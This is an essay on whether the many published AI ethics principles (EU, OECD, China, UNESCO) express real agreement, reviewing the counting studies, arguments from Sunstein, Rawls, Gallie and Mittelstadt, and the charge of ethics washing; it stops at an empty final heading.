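# Do Shared AI Ethics Principles Mean the Same Thing in Practice?

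## What the AI principles say and how agreement on them was measured

AI ethics principles are short, general statements about what artificial intelligence should be like and how the people who build and use it should behave. Examples are that AI should be fair and transparent, and that humans should stay in control of it. Governments, companies, professional societies and international organisations began publishing lists of such principles in large numbers around 2016, and several hundred now exist. The lists look very similar, but people dispute whether that similarity amounts to agreement. The answer affects how much an international rule on AI could rely on these principles.

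Two governments could sign the statement "AI should be fair" and each honor it, as they understand it, with different policies. One might pass a law requiring a bank's lending software to approve men and women with the same finances at rates no more than two percentage points apart, and allowing a woman the software turned down to sue. The other might take fairness to mean that poorer provinces get their share of the benefits, so its industry ministry asks technology firms to open AI services there and report on them once a year.

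The two governments share a principle, a general statement of what AI should be or do. Each has drawn from it an obligation, a duty specific enough that someone can be found to have kept or broken it. Obligations are compatible if one company can meet both and each government accepts compliance with the other's as compliance with its own. One company could meet both of these, but neither government would accept the other's programme.

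### The main texts

In April 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published the first of the four best-known texts, the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) summarises the guidelines as four principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and "explicability") with seven requirements under them, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability.

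A month later the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted five principles, which it revised in 2024. They cover inclusive growth and well-being, human rights and democratic values (including fairness and privacy), transparency, safety and security, and accountability. China's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI* followed in June 2019, with eight principles that include fairness and justice, respect for privacy, and safety paired with "controllability". *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics?* points out that this was a government text, unlike the better-publicised Beijing AI Principles, which came from outside government with official endorsement. The study also found that Chinese academics writing about AI ethics cited the EU experts' guidelines 40 times and the Chinese government's principles 21 times, so some of the common vocabulary probably comes from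 people reading each other's documents.

UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, has the widest membership of the four issuers. Its member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. The Recommendation has ten principles, and *The generative AI ethics landscape as seen by Chinese middle school students* cites three as examples: proportionality and doing no harm, safety and security, and fairness and non-discrimination. Fairness appears by name in all four sets of principles.

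All four are soft law. Ienca and Vayena (2020), in *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe, define soft law instruments as normative documents that are not legally enforceable but are persuasive, and can influence decisions in practice much as binding rules do. By contrast, states that ratify a treaty take on legal duties to each other, and another party to the treaty can accuse them of a breach. Statutes and regulations bind people and companies within a jurisdiction.

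How precise a text is doesn't depend on whether it is legally binding. In 2020 the EU expert group turned its seven requirements into checklists, and a company could clearly fail an item, though no law would punish the failure. A treaty clause under which the parties "shall promote fair AI" would be binding, but so vague that they could hardly violate it.

Most of the AI principles are vague and not legally binding. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) classed 98% of 200 guidelines from 37 countries as soft law. Only 4.5% proposed anything stricter (a document could do both), though 18.7% did among documents from governments, which, unlike companies, can make binding law. Nearly two thirds of the guidelines date from 2017 to 2019, before the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, so these figures describe the first wave of guidelines, not the present state of AI law.

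### How reviewers counted

By early 2018, new sets of AI principles were appearing so fast that Jessica Fjeld, a researcher at Harvard, was keeping them in browser tabs and printouts. She saw "recurring vocabulary, but how similar was it really?" (Berkman Klein Center, *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, 2020). Several teams had the same question at about the same time and began counting what the documents had in common.

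Researchers mostly compare later counts of AI ethics guidelines with the one in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019). The three ethicists, all at ETH Zurich, went through four web pages that listed AI guidelines, searched Google for six phrases such as "AI principles" and screened the results down to the 200th. They then checked the references in the documents they had found. When they stopped on April 23, 2019, they had 84 documents.

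One researcher tagged every relevant passage, producing 3,457 tags, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Two researchers then sorted these tags into eleven broader categories, using the moral philosophy literature as a guide. The published score for each category is the number of documents in which it appears at least once. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

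Ienca and Vayena repeated the exercise a year later with 116 documents and nearly the same categories:

| Category | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Ienca and Vayena, 116 documents | Ideas that counted towards it in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 (87%) | 101 (87%) | explainability, interpretability, communication, disclosure, "showing" and others |
| Justice and fairness | 68 (81%) | 97 (84%) | equality, bias, diversity, access, redress, challenge and others |
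| Non-maleficence | 60 (71%) | 84 (72%) | safety, security, harm, protection, precaution and others |
| Responsibility | 60 (71%) | 79 (68%) | accountability, liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 (56%) | 74 (64%) | personal or private information |

The percentages are nearly the same in both reviews, but this is a weaker replication than it looks. Ienca and Vayena began their search from the earlier review's list, so many of the same documents went through the same screening twice.

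The makeup of the sample matters as much. The United States and the United Kingdom together issued 34 of the 84 documents, while African and South American countries are represented only through international bodies. The search covered English, German, French, Italian and Greek, and the published list contains nothing issued in China. The cut-off date also fell before the OECD, China and UNESCO adopted their texts, so only the EU guidelines, of the four documents described above, are among the 84. The study therefore cannot show a "global convergence" that includes China, although people cite it for that.

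*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) examined a smaller, more selective set of 36 prominent documents. It identified 47 principles and grouped them under eight themes, which it called a "normative core". Three of the themes were fairness, privacy and accountability. The others were that AI should be safe and secure, that its workings should be open and explainable, that people should stay in control of it, that its developers should behave professionally, and that it should serve human values. According to Corrêa and colleagues' account of the results, fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents and human control in 69%.

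To build a sample that didn't depend on how well known the documents were, Corrêa and colleagues merged two public collections of guidelines and added more from web searches. They sorted the resulting 200 documents under 17 principles. The five most common principles were again close to the familiar ones, but included a broad category for reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, found in 78% of the documents. The sample was more than twice the size of the earlier one but still geographically uneven. The United States supplied 58 documents, China 11, all of Latin America seven, and Africa one. The reviewers attribute part of this imbalance to the five languages they worked in and to where they knew to look. They also note that 17 African Union states already had data protection laws, which a search for "AI guidelines" would miss.

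The newest overview, by Papademas and colleagues, is a review of ten reviews. Each of the ten covers between 6 and 200 documents and reports between three and ten principles on which those documents converge. Justice or fairness is on nine of the ten lists. However, one team chose its four principles before it began reading, so its list did not come from the documents. The reviews also share sources. For example, one of the two collections that Corrêa and colleagues used came from another of the ten reviews. This overlap makes their agreement considerably weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent reviews would be.

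### How coding produces agreement

The authors counted honestly and published enough of their method for anyone to see where the agreement comes from. For example, one guideline's only demand under fairness might be that developers check their training data for bias, while another's might be that people harmed by an automated decision can appeal to a human official. A researcher would tag the first passage "bias" and the second "redress", then sort both tags into "justice and fairness". Each document would score one, giving two out of two, or full agreement on fairness, even though the documents have no demand in common.

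The same thing happens with real documents. Corrêa and colleagues compare two whose definitions of fairness fall in the same category. In a policy paper from the Internet Society, fairness is about AI providing "socio-economic opportunities for all", while in a set of principles from New Zealand, it means that AI systems "do not unjustly harm". A government could meet the New Zealand definition by leaving people alone, but it would have to fund programmes to meet the Internet Society's.

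In Jobin and colleagues' scheme, "justice and fairness" is the broadest category, with sixteen ideas ranging from consistency and plurality to remedy and distribution. Transparency has eight ideas. Dignity has one and appears in 13 documents. The number of ideas in a category can't fully explain how many documents mention it, since privacy appears in 47 documents with only two ideas and responsibility in 60 with four. Causation may also run the other way, because the researcher tagged whatever turned up, and a subject that many people write about will collect many different tags.

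A cruder form of this problem affects one of Ienca and Vayena's findings. To compare regions, they added an automated search that counted a theme as present if any one of its keywords appeared once in a document. By that measure, the themes of privacy and of justice and fairness varied least between Council of Europe members and the rest of the world, which they describe as a high degree of "cross-cultural stability". That may be right for privacy, but a single use of "equality", "diversity" or "access" was enough to count fairness as present, so the search would show stability almost anywhere.

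Measured agreement can fall when a broad principle is divided into more specific demands. In *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon coded 40 English-language guidelines for 49 separate principles. Transparency appeared in 97.5% of the documents, and explainability, which Jobin and colleagues count as part of transparency, appeared in 77.5%. Intelligibility, the demand that people who use or oversee a system can understand it, appeared in 22 of the 40 (55%). It was in 64.3% of documents from public bodies, 71.4% of those from experts and 25% of those from companies. Companies, which would have to do much of the explaining, wrote 12 of the 40 documents but 9 of the 18 that leave intelligibility out.

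The result also depends on whose documents are counted. About seven in ten of the public bodies' documents mentioned freedom, and almost as many of the experts' did, but none of the companies' documents singled it out. The overall average is 47.5%, which excludes freedom from any "core" that requires a majority. Rudschies and colleagues compared four earlier reviews and found that only justice and fairness appeared on every core list. They suspect that the search for common ground hides the disagreements that most need to be discussed.

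The categories are not arbitrary. Similar terms such as "explainable" and "explicable" have to be grouped before documents can be compared, and Corrêa and colleagues gave a principle its own category only if it had more than ten mentions. Still, in another version of the paper, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2024) say that defining the categories was subjective. A count of this kind can show that different documents name the same principles, but not whether the principles mean the same thing in each.

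### The disagreements that the reviewers found

The reviewers knew this, and quoting only their numbers is unfair to them. Jobin and colleagues announce a global convergence in their abstract, but in the same sentence they say that the documents diverge on how to interpret the principles, why the principles matter, which issues and actors they apply to, and how to put them into practice.

For example, the documents that call for transparency, the most popular principle, differ on what to disclose: source code, how the system uses data, its limitations, who is responsible for it, or who has invested in it. They also differ on how to achieve transparency. Data protection offices and non-profits tended to want audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. This choice affects how much power outsiders have, because an audit lets them examine a company's system, whereas a technical fix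 leaves the company to examine itself.

Jobin and colleagues report that the documents "rarely defined" responsibility and variously assigned it to the developer, the designer, the institution or the whole industry. A few left open whether an AI system might itself be accountable. Four years later, Corrêa and colleagues found guidelines that extended accountability to users and even to algorithms.

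Some of the principles also conflict in practice. Removing bias from a system may require larger and more varied sets of personal data, while protecting privacy may require letting people withhold their data. Jobin and colleagues found no agreement on which principle should take priority in such cases or on who should enforce the result. A year later, Ienca and Vayena wrote that the guidelines agree on generic principles but "sharply disagree over the details of what should be done in practice". The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt had by then argued that principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI.

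### Five questions to ask of a principle

If shared words are weak evidence, something else has to do the comparing. Lawyers faced with a vague duty ask for its parts, and the same can be done with any AI principle. Who owes the duty? To whom? What conduct does it require? At what threshold does someone breach it? Who judges, and with what consequence? Together the answers give the principle's operational meaning, which is what it requires people to do once it has been turned into law, standards or engineering. Here are the two governments from the beginning, both of them signatories to "AI should be fair":

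| Question | The lending law | The provincial programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | Banks | Technology firms |
| To whom? | Loan applicants | Residents of poorer provinces |
| What conduct? | Approving equally placed men and women at similar rates | Opening AI services and reporting on them |
| What threshold? | A gap of more than two percentage points | None |
| Who judges, with what consequence? | A court, which can award damages | A ministry, which reads the reports |

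They differ on every line. Real cases are usually less tidy, and two states may well agree on the conduct and disagree only about who judges it. That would be a much smaller disagreement, but it would look the same as a large one in the counts.

These questions can be applied to two passages on transparency that Corrêa and colleagues quote side by side, one from the research institute of Tencent, the Chinese internet company, and the other from the consultancy PwC. Both passages count toward the tally for transparency. Tencent's institute says individuals and users should get "sufficient information" about a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact, and explanations of decisions "when appropriate". PwC lists more beneficiaries, including regulators, data scientists and business sponsors as well as consumers. It says they should be able to see the underlying models and the training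 data, and promptly get the reasoning behind "each decision". The two passages therefore differ on the conduct required and the threshold, but neither names anyone who would decide whether an explanation was good enough.

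## The view that the agreement is real and useful

Most people who defend the shared principles concede that the wording is vague. They still think the agreement has some value, because the same few concerns keep coming up and because lawmakers and engineers need a common starting point.

### The "normative core"

Fjeld's team at Harvard made this claim cautiously, writing that its eight themes "may represent" the normative core of a principle-based approach to AI and that the conversation was "beginning to converge". Read this way, the core is a minimum agenda. A government could rank the themes as it liked, but if it ignored privacy or accountability, it would leave out something that most other groups that wrote principles think matters. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) cites a similar result from a larger sample. The Linking AI Principles project compared more than 100 initiatives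 and found broad consensus on a core set of values.

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, tried to make the overlap useful. They worried that so many lists would confuse people, and that organisations might "shop" for the list that suited them. They took six prominent documents, including the Asilomar AI Principles and a House of Lords report, and found that the 47 principles in them all fitted under five headings. Four came from medical ethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The fifth was "explicability", which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for how it works. In a table of the six documents against the five principles, 27 of the 30 cells were filled. Floridi and Cowls offered the five principles as a framework for legislators and standards bodies to use in writing detailed rules.

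The frame spread quickly. AI4People, a European forum, used it for 20 recommendations to the European Commission. The EU's expert group then largely adopted it, including four of the five principles in the EU guidelines. Those guidelines influenced the OECD's principles, which reached 42 countries. Defenders can fairly cite this as a sign that the frame was useful. But it is poor evidence that people arrived at the same principles independently, since Floridi chaired AI4People and sat on the EU group.

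Floridi and Cowls themselves warn that the documents often use similar terms to mean different things. On autonomy, for example, the House of Lords report says AI should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive" people, while the Asilomar text says humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions". An army that deliberately let software pick its targets would breach the Lords' principle but could satisfy Asilomar's.

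*Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), a comparison of Chinese and EU principles, makes the more basic objection that ethical pluralism is less about different answers to a common question than about which questions people think are worth asking. A count of common themes misses any question that only one side asks. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* describes Chinese governance proposals as giving priority to national sovereignty and social stability, and neither is among the Harvard team's eight themes. The core could therefore be real and still leave out what some governments would defend most strongly. Reviewers could at least test whether the convergence was independent by tracing which documents borrowed from others, excluding those that did, and counting the themes again.

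### Agreement without a shared theory

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best theoretical argument for this view, though he was writing about courts rather than AI. Judges disagree about liberty, equality and property much as other citizens do, yet they have to decide many cases quickly and keep working together. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) observed that they manage this by agreeing on who wins and on a narrow reason for it, without trying to settle the deeper theory.

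People can also support the same law for different reasons. One person may support a law protecting endangered species because she believes we have duties to nature, another because ecosystems need the species to stay stable, and a third because an obscure plant may turn out to contain a medicine. They can pass the law without settling which of them is right. Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, and he thought it had a moral advantage as well as a practical one, because people can reach a decision without attacking each other's deepest commitments.

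People can also agree on an abstraction and disagree about what follows from it. Sunstein's lecture separates three cases, to which AI counterparts are easy to add:

| What people agree on | What they leave open | Sunstein's example | An AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general principle | What it requires in particular cases | Racial equality, with no agreement on affirmative action | "AI should be fair" |
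| A mid-level principle | Both the theory behind it and its application to hard cases | Government may not discriminate by race, with no agreement on segregating prisons during racial tension | "Hiring software must not discriminate by sex" |
| A particular outcome and a narrow rule | The deeper theory | A 60 mph speed limit, which applies to the defendant Jones | "This product failed a required safety test and may not go on sale" |

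Most of the AI principles belong in the top row, while most of Sunstein's argument is about the bottom row. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), he advises people who cannot agree on an abstraction to move to something more particular. People writing AI principles have mostly done the opposite.

Some of the argument does apply here. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) calls agreements on abstract formulations such as freedom of speech "crucial to constitution-making". Similarly, American legislators could often create a regulatory agency only because they agreed that its rules should be "feasible" or leave "a margin of safety" without first settling the details.

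But in that case one agency worked out what "feasible" meant, and its answer applied to every company it regulated. When two governments agree that "AI should be fair", each works out the meaning for itself, and no court or agency has authority over both. The analogy with constitutions therefore works well within a single country or the EU, but poorly between China and the United States. States that sign a general principle get the benefit of mutual respect, since none has to give up its own philosophy, but signing doesn't settle any dispute between them.

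Researchers could test whether a stronger agreement exists underneath the principles by giving regulators in several countries the same concrete cases, such as a loan refusal that nobody can explain, and comparing their verdicts and reasons. If the verdicts matched more often than the reasons did, the regulators would have the kind of agreement that Sunstein valued most. The agreed cases would also help people decide new ones. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) describes such agreements as the "fixed points" from which people can reason by analogy. Some researchers who work on aligning AI models with human values have already turned to precedents for guidance, a method that Caputo compares with Sunstein's account of law in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026).

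### Applying the idea to AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy to address a dispute among researchers. One camp worried about present harms such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and the other about what much more capable systems might do later. Stix and Maas argued that the two camps could work together without resolving their disagreement, provided that it was hard to settle and the practical problem was urgent.

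Stix and Maas suggested several places to start, including military AI, disinformation and norms for publishing risky research. On publication, for example, one researcher might want caution because criminals could exploit a new model, and another because open development could lead to dangerous systems decades later. Both could support the same review before release. Stix and Maas also thought that a divided field would lose influence. They contrasted nanotechnology researchers, who feuded publicly in the early 2000s, with the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems. Those scientists maintained strong consensus on concrete goals, built links to their Soviet counterparts and helped lay the groundwork for the 1972 arms control treaty.

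The proposal has weaknesses, most of which Stix and Maas list. People who skip the theory may not know where their agreement ends until a new case breaks it. They may also settle on a policy too early, when a longer argument would have led both sides to a better one. The worst outcome, according to Stix and Maas, is an agreement that never leads to a policy. They contrast a certification scheme that names specific safety tests with the statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development". The vague statement hides the disagreement and produces no action, which they call a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario". Stix was coordinating the EU's expert group on AI when she co-wrote this, so she was close to the making of such principles.

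The two camps also had more in common than rival governments do. Both wanted responsible AI policy, and neither was trying to gain a military or commercial lead over the other. Governments may have reasons for keeping a principle vague that researchers in either camp would not share.

### Overlapping consensus and human rights

The philosopher John Rawls had a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applied it to AI. Gabriel argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone by evidence and reason alone, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on people who reject it. He concludes that the task is to find principles that people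 can accept while continuing to disagree about morality.

Each country could use its own principles of justice for this, but Gabriel thinks that would only work up to a point. Some oppressive practices have wide local support, decent societies can come into conflict, and AI may be as hard to divide along borders as the internet. He therefore looks for global principles, and human rights are his leading candidate. One person may support them because human life is sacred, another because the state has a contract with its citizens, and a third because they reduce suffering, but all three can agree that people deserve protection from violence. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

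Critics reply that the agreement ends when the cases get specific. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) supports using human rights for AI but also quotes the objection that what one society regards as a violation, another "may properly" consider lawful. According to Gabriel, rights not to be harmed have wide support but rule out only a limited class of actions, while rights to goods such as health care would give designers more guidance on what to aim for but are less widely accepted. If this holds generally, principles lose support as they become more specific. Human rights also mainly govern what states owe to individuals, so someone still has to work out what they require of an AI system.

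Gabriel finds the convergence on AI principles promising but asks whether the key terms are "placeholders" for disagreement. He separates two kinds of difference that people often confuse. Having different reasons for a principle does no harm and may even help, but disagreeing about what it means, whom it binds or how to carry it out causes trouble. In 2020 he thought that talk of an overlapping consensus might be premature, and he set three conditions for a real one: the process must include people from many cultures, the principles must give concrete guidance, and people must still endorse them after seeing them in practice.

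UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted their Recommendation the following year, which helps with the first condition. The third condition is the most revealing because it tests whether governments still support a principle after a ruling has gone against them.

### How much of the difference is misunderstanding

The arguments so far assume deep disagreement and look for ways around it. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), based in Britain and China, question how deep it is in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*. They argue that misunderstanding undermines trust between East Asia and the West more than people suppose, and that fundamental disagreement undermines it less.

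Privacy is one of the paper's main examples. Many Western commentators assume that China cares little about it, but in 2019 the Chinese Ministry of Public Security investigated 683 apps and banned 100 for failing to meet data privacy standards. Chinese observers tend to treat the United States as the whole of the West and overlook how much American and European privacy rules differ. Another example is China's social credit system, which Western media often describe as a single score for all 1.4 billion citizens. The scholars the paper cites describe a collection of separate schemes, with scores mostly coming from financial institutions.

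These corrections matter, but they settle less than they seem to. The app bans show only that the Chinese government makes companies protect personal data, not what the government owes its citizens when it collects the data itself. That question concerns the relationship between the individual, society and the state, where ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep disagreements remain. They also give examples of misunderstanding but don't measure how much of the mistrust it explains. An experiment could measure some of this by asking Chinese and European officials how far apart they think their privacy rules are and whether they would cooperate, giving half of them an accurate account of the other side's law, and then asking again.

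Their other argument would hold even if the differences turned out to be large. They say countries don't need to agree on everything and, in some fields, shouldn't try. Cultures may weigh trade-offs in health care differently, and regional standards can reflect that. Agreement matters more for military systems that react faster than humans can judge, because one country's choices could set off a conflict that involves others. Even there, states can agree on a practical rule without agreeing on its philosophical basis.

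The philosopher Wong objected that norms with different justifications in each culture risk becoming too "thin", with no moral content left. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is more robust when several traditions support it, citing Buddhist and Western thinkers who arrived at the same human rights through different reasoning. This is a good answer when the traditions support the same conduct. If they share only the sentence "AI should be fair", the extra justifications strengthen support for the sentence without clarifying what it requires.

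### What a vague text can do that silence cannot

A vague text can put a subject on the agenda. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues report that the EU expert group's work strongly influenced the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, which set out options for binding rules. The US Department of Defense adopted its own AI principles after 15 months of consultation, then hired staff to implement them. Both institutions might have acted anyway, but the claim that the principles shaped the agenda is fairly easy to check. If it is true, later laws should borrow the principles' categories, and legislators should have given less attention to problems the principles overlooked.

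The agreement also gives critics a standard to cite. Gabriel notes that people in the United States criticised algorithms that recommend parole decisions for departing from ideas of fairness on which the criminal justice system already rested. An official who has publicly promised fairness has to answer such criticism, and some scholars expect this kind of pressure to grow until even reluctant states conform, which they call a norm cascade. However, a vague promise also helps a company accused of unfairness, because it can choose a definition of fairness that its product meets, much as Floridi and Cowls feared that organisations would shop among lists of principles. Researchers could examine complaints to see how often citing a principle led anyone to change a system.

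Finally, general wording can keep rivals talking when they would not sign anything more specific. Stix and Maas credit incompletely theorised agreement with making the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible, and the drafters of UNESCO's bioethics declarations also defended general wording. Talks can be valuable before they produce anything. In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh points to the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists exchanged views throughout the Cold War, even when cooperation between their governments seemed unlikely.

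However, the missile scientists of the same period were discussing the more definite question of whether to build one particular kind of weapon. Parties can also discuss a shared concern and still disagree widely. By 2018, 90 countries had made statements on lethal autonomous weapons, mostly in the same UN forum, but only 28 supported a ban. It is hard to test whether a shared text keeps such talks going, because states that are willing to sign one are probably also more willing to attend.

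## The view that shared words hide disagreement

Jobin and colleagues found that AI ethics guidelines share a vocabulary but interpret it differently. Critics of the principles argue that this was predictable, because governments and companies can all endorse "fairness" if each reads its own politics into the word. The philosophical part of this argument is much older than AI ethics.

### Essentially contested concepts

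The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that disputes about art, democracy or social justice can go on indefinitely even if everyone involved is reasonable and well informed. If two people disagree about whether a picture is a work of art, looking at it more closely may not help, because they have different ideas of what a work of art is. It can settle whether the artist used oils or tempera, since people who disagree about that usually agree about what oil paint is.

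Gallie's model was an imaginary sport, something like skittles, with no points and no referee. The champions are whoever plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for spin, and each team's supporters can give good reasons for thinking their team plays the game as it should be played. There is no general rule for choosing between them.

Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. People must use the word to praise an achievement, and the achievement must have several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders. What counts as success must be open to unpredictable change. Each side must know that others use the word differently, and must defend its own use against theirs. The last two conditions rule out cases where people are using one word for two things. All sides must accept the authority of a common model, which Gallie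 called an exemplar, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps sustain the exemplar's achievement. For democracy, the exemplar is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality. Some people who accept this exemplar think democracy mainly means that a majority can remove the government, others that anyone can rise to high office, and others that citizens take a continuous part in politics.

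A dictionary can list all these uses, which doesn't settle the dispute, or choose one, which takes a side. Bowker and Atkinson (2026), in *When I say … essentially contested concept*, say that making a word more precise fixes it if it is vague but impoverishes it if it is contested. Gallie distinguished the two less sharply, since he thought contested concepts were also "persistently vague".

Fairness fits most of this well. Gallie found two popular ideas of social justice, one in which people get what they have earned and another in which everyone who co-operates gets enough for a decent life. A bank that held the first idea might want software that ranks loan applicants strictly by how likely they are to repay, while one that held the second might also want to make sure that people in poor districts could borrow at all. More data about the borrowers wouldn't settle which bank was fairer.

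Dignity is at least as open to interpretation. McCrudden (2008), in *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights*, argued that beyond a basic minimum there is little common understanding of what dignity requires, either within countries or between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* distinguishes a conception that gives people rights from one that gives them obligations of virtue. Suppose a care home resident would rather be washed by a robot than by a nurse. The choice is probably his if dignity is about his rights, but if it is about how people ought to treat each other, the home might be wrong to let a robot wash him even though he asked for it.

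It is less clear that AI principles meet the exemplar condition. Gallie took seriously the objection that his teams might only think they were playing the same game. The lending law and the provincial programme described earlier look like such a case. One government was worried about sex discrimination and the other about regional inequality, and if they used a different word for each concern, they might find that they didn't disagree. Better drafting could clear up that kind of confusion, but it could not settle a dispute between two governments that both want to prevent discrimination and disagree about what matters most in it.

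### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, applied Gallie's idea to AI and added a practical argument. The AI principles gain some credibility from their resemblance to those of medical ethics. In medicine, hospitals and ethics committees start from a few general principles, then specify and balance them case by case, an approach medical ethicists call principlism. Mittelstadt identified four things that make this approach work in medicine and that AI development lacked.

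Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and doctors have fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act in someone else's best interests. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. Their companies owe fiduciary duties to shareholders, and the people a system judges may want different things from the firm that bought it, so deciding what is "fair" becomes a competition between interests. Mittelstadt considered the objection that hospitals also need money and that private companies develop many treatments, but answered that strict regulation keeps both from sacrificing patients' well-being to profit.

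Medicine also has a long professional history, including terrible failures to learn from. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was paternalistic, and later versions gave more weight to patients' autonomy. Nazi experiments on prisoners led to the Nuremberg Code of 1947, and abuses in the Tuskegee syphilis study helped bring about the Belmont Report of 1978. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history. Doctors often see the results of their mistakes, but AI developers are further from the people they affect and may never hear of an applicant whom their model wrongly turned down.

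The third difference is that medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice. Doctors on the ward follow hospital policies and precedents, which committees and professional boards have developed and revised over many years, and rarely reason directly from a principle like "beneficence". Methods for building values into software existed in 2019, but researchers had tried them mostly in universities. These methods were better at bringing the right people into the discussion than at determining what the software should do.

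Finally, a negligent doctor can be sued and lose their licence to practise, whereas a member expelled from a computing association for breaking its code of ethics can go on writing software. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of the ACM, one of the largest such associations, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis that found codes reduced unethical behaviour only where organisations made them part of their culture and enforced them.

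### From a principle to a rule

Mittelstadt's central argument is that the justification a principle gains from wide consensus "does not transfer" to the rules derived from it. Someone has to turn the principle into a more specific norm, and then turn the norm into a requirement that an engineer can build and test. Each step involves a moral choice that the principle leaves open, so each step needs its own justification.

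Imagine an employer whose software shortlists 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, mostly because it rewards unbroken years of work. Two countries that have signed the same principle could respond like this:

| Step | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Hiring software must be fair | Hiring software must be fair |
| Norm | Applicants with the same record get the same result | Men and women get similar results |
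| Requirement | The software may not use an applicant's sex | The software must use applicants' sex to adjust scores until the shortlisting rates match |

An employer filling one job under both laws could not obey both, because Country A forbids what Country B requires. Country A accepts a career break as a reason to rank someone lower, while Country B does not, at least when women take most of the breaks. Both countries can cite the principle, so it gives no reason to prefer either rule. The norms are close to what researchers call individual and group fairness, which can conflict, as *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness* (2025) notes.

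Agreement on fairness still rules some things out, since neither country could defend software that rejected every woman. Mittelstadt's argument is also about justification, and it doesn't show that countries will choose different rules. The smaller country might copy the larger one's rule, but then the shared principle would not be the reason their rules matched.

People must also make choices when the principles they accept conflict, as fairness and privacy sometimes do. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, adds the example of diagnostic software, which could save lives but requires patients' data to develop. Canca thinks moral theories can help people choose, since a utilitarian, for instance, at least has a principle for trading health against privacy. But this helps only people who share the theory, and those who signed the AI principles do not.

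### Principles as a substitute for regulation

Some critics go further and say that companies promote ethics principles to put off laws. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the EU's expert group, calls this "ethics washing". Times Higher Education quotes him as saying that industry cultivates ethical debates "in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation.

The most detailed evidence comes from the drafting of the EU guidelines. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, Metzinger and a colleague from the retailer Zalando had to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, and automated identification of people by their faces. Industry members then pressed the group to drop the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Companies and their lobby groups held 26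 of the 52 seats, while only four members were ethics experts. The group also stopped discussing legislation for months because of fears that the guidelines would be late.

Much of this account comes from people who lost the argument, and one of them blamed a lobbyist, who declined to comment. Metzinger himself called the guidelines the best document on the subject anywhere. The European Commission also proposed a binding law, the AI Act, in 2021. The Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, so versions of at least two of the deleted red lines are now law. Research on autonomous weapons is not on the list. If companies hoped to prevent regulation in Europe, they failed, though they may have delayed it.

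Companies' voluntary promises can reduce the demand for regulation, at least in environmental policy. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, ran experiments in which they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. If people react to AI principles in the same way, one company's principles would do little to hold off a law, but an industry-wide pledge could do more. The experiments measured people's preferences and did not track what legislatures later passed.

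The charge may also need updating, because companies now talk less about ethics than about safety. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles published on OpenAI's website up to July 2025 and found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16. "Safe" and its variants appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. This suggests that critics should look at the company's promises about safety, which could put off regulation just as well as promises about ethics.

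### Three claims that critics run together

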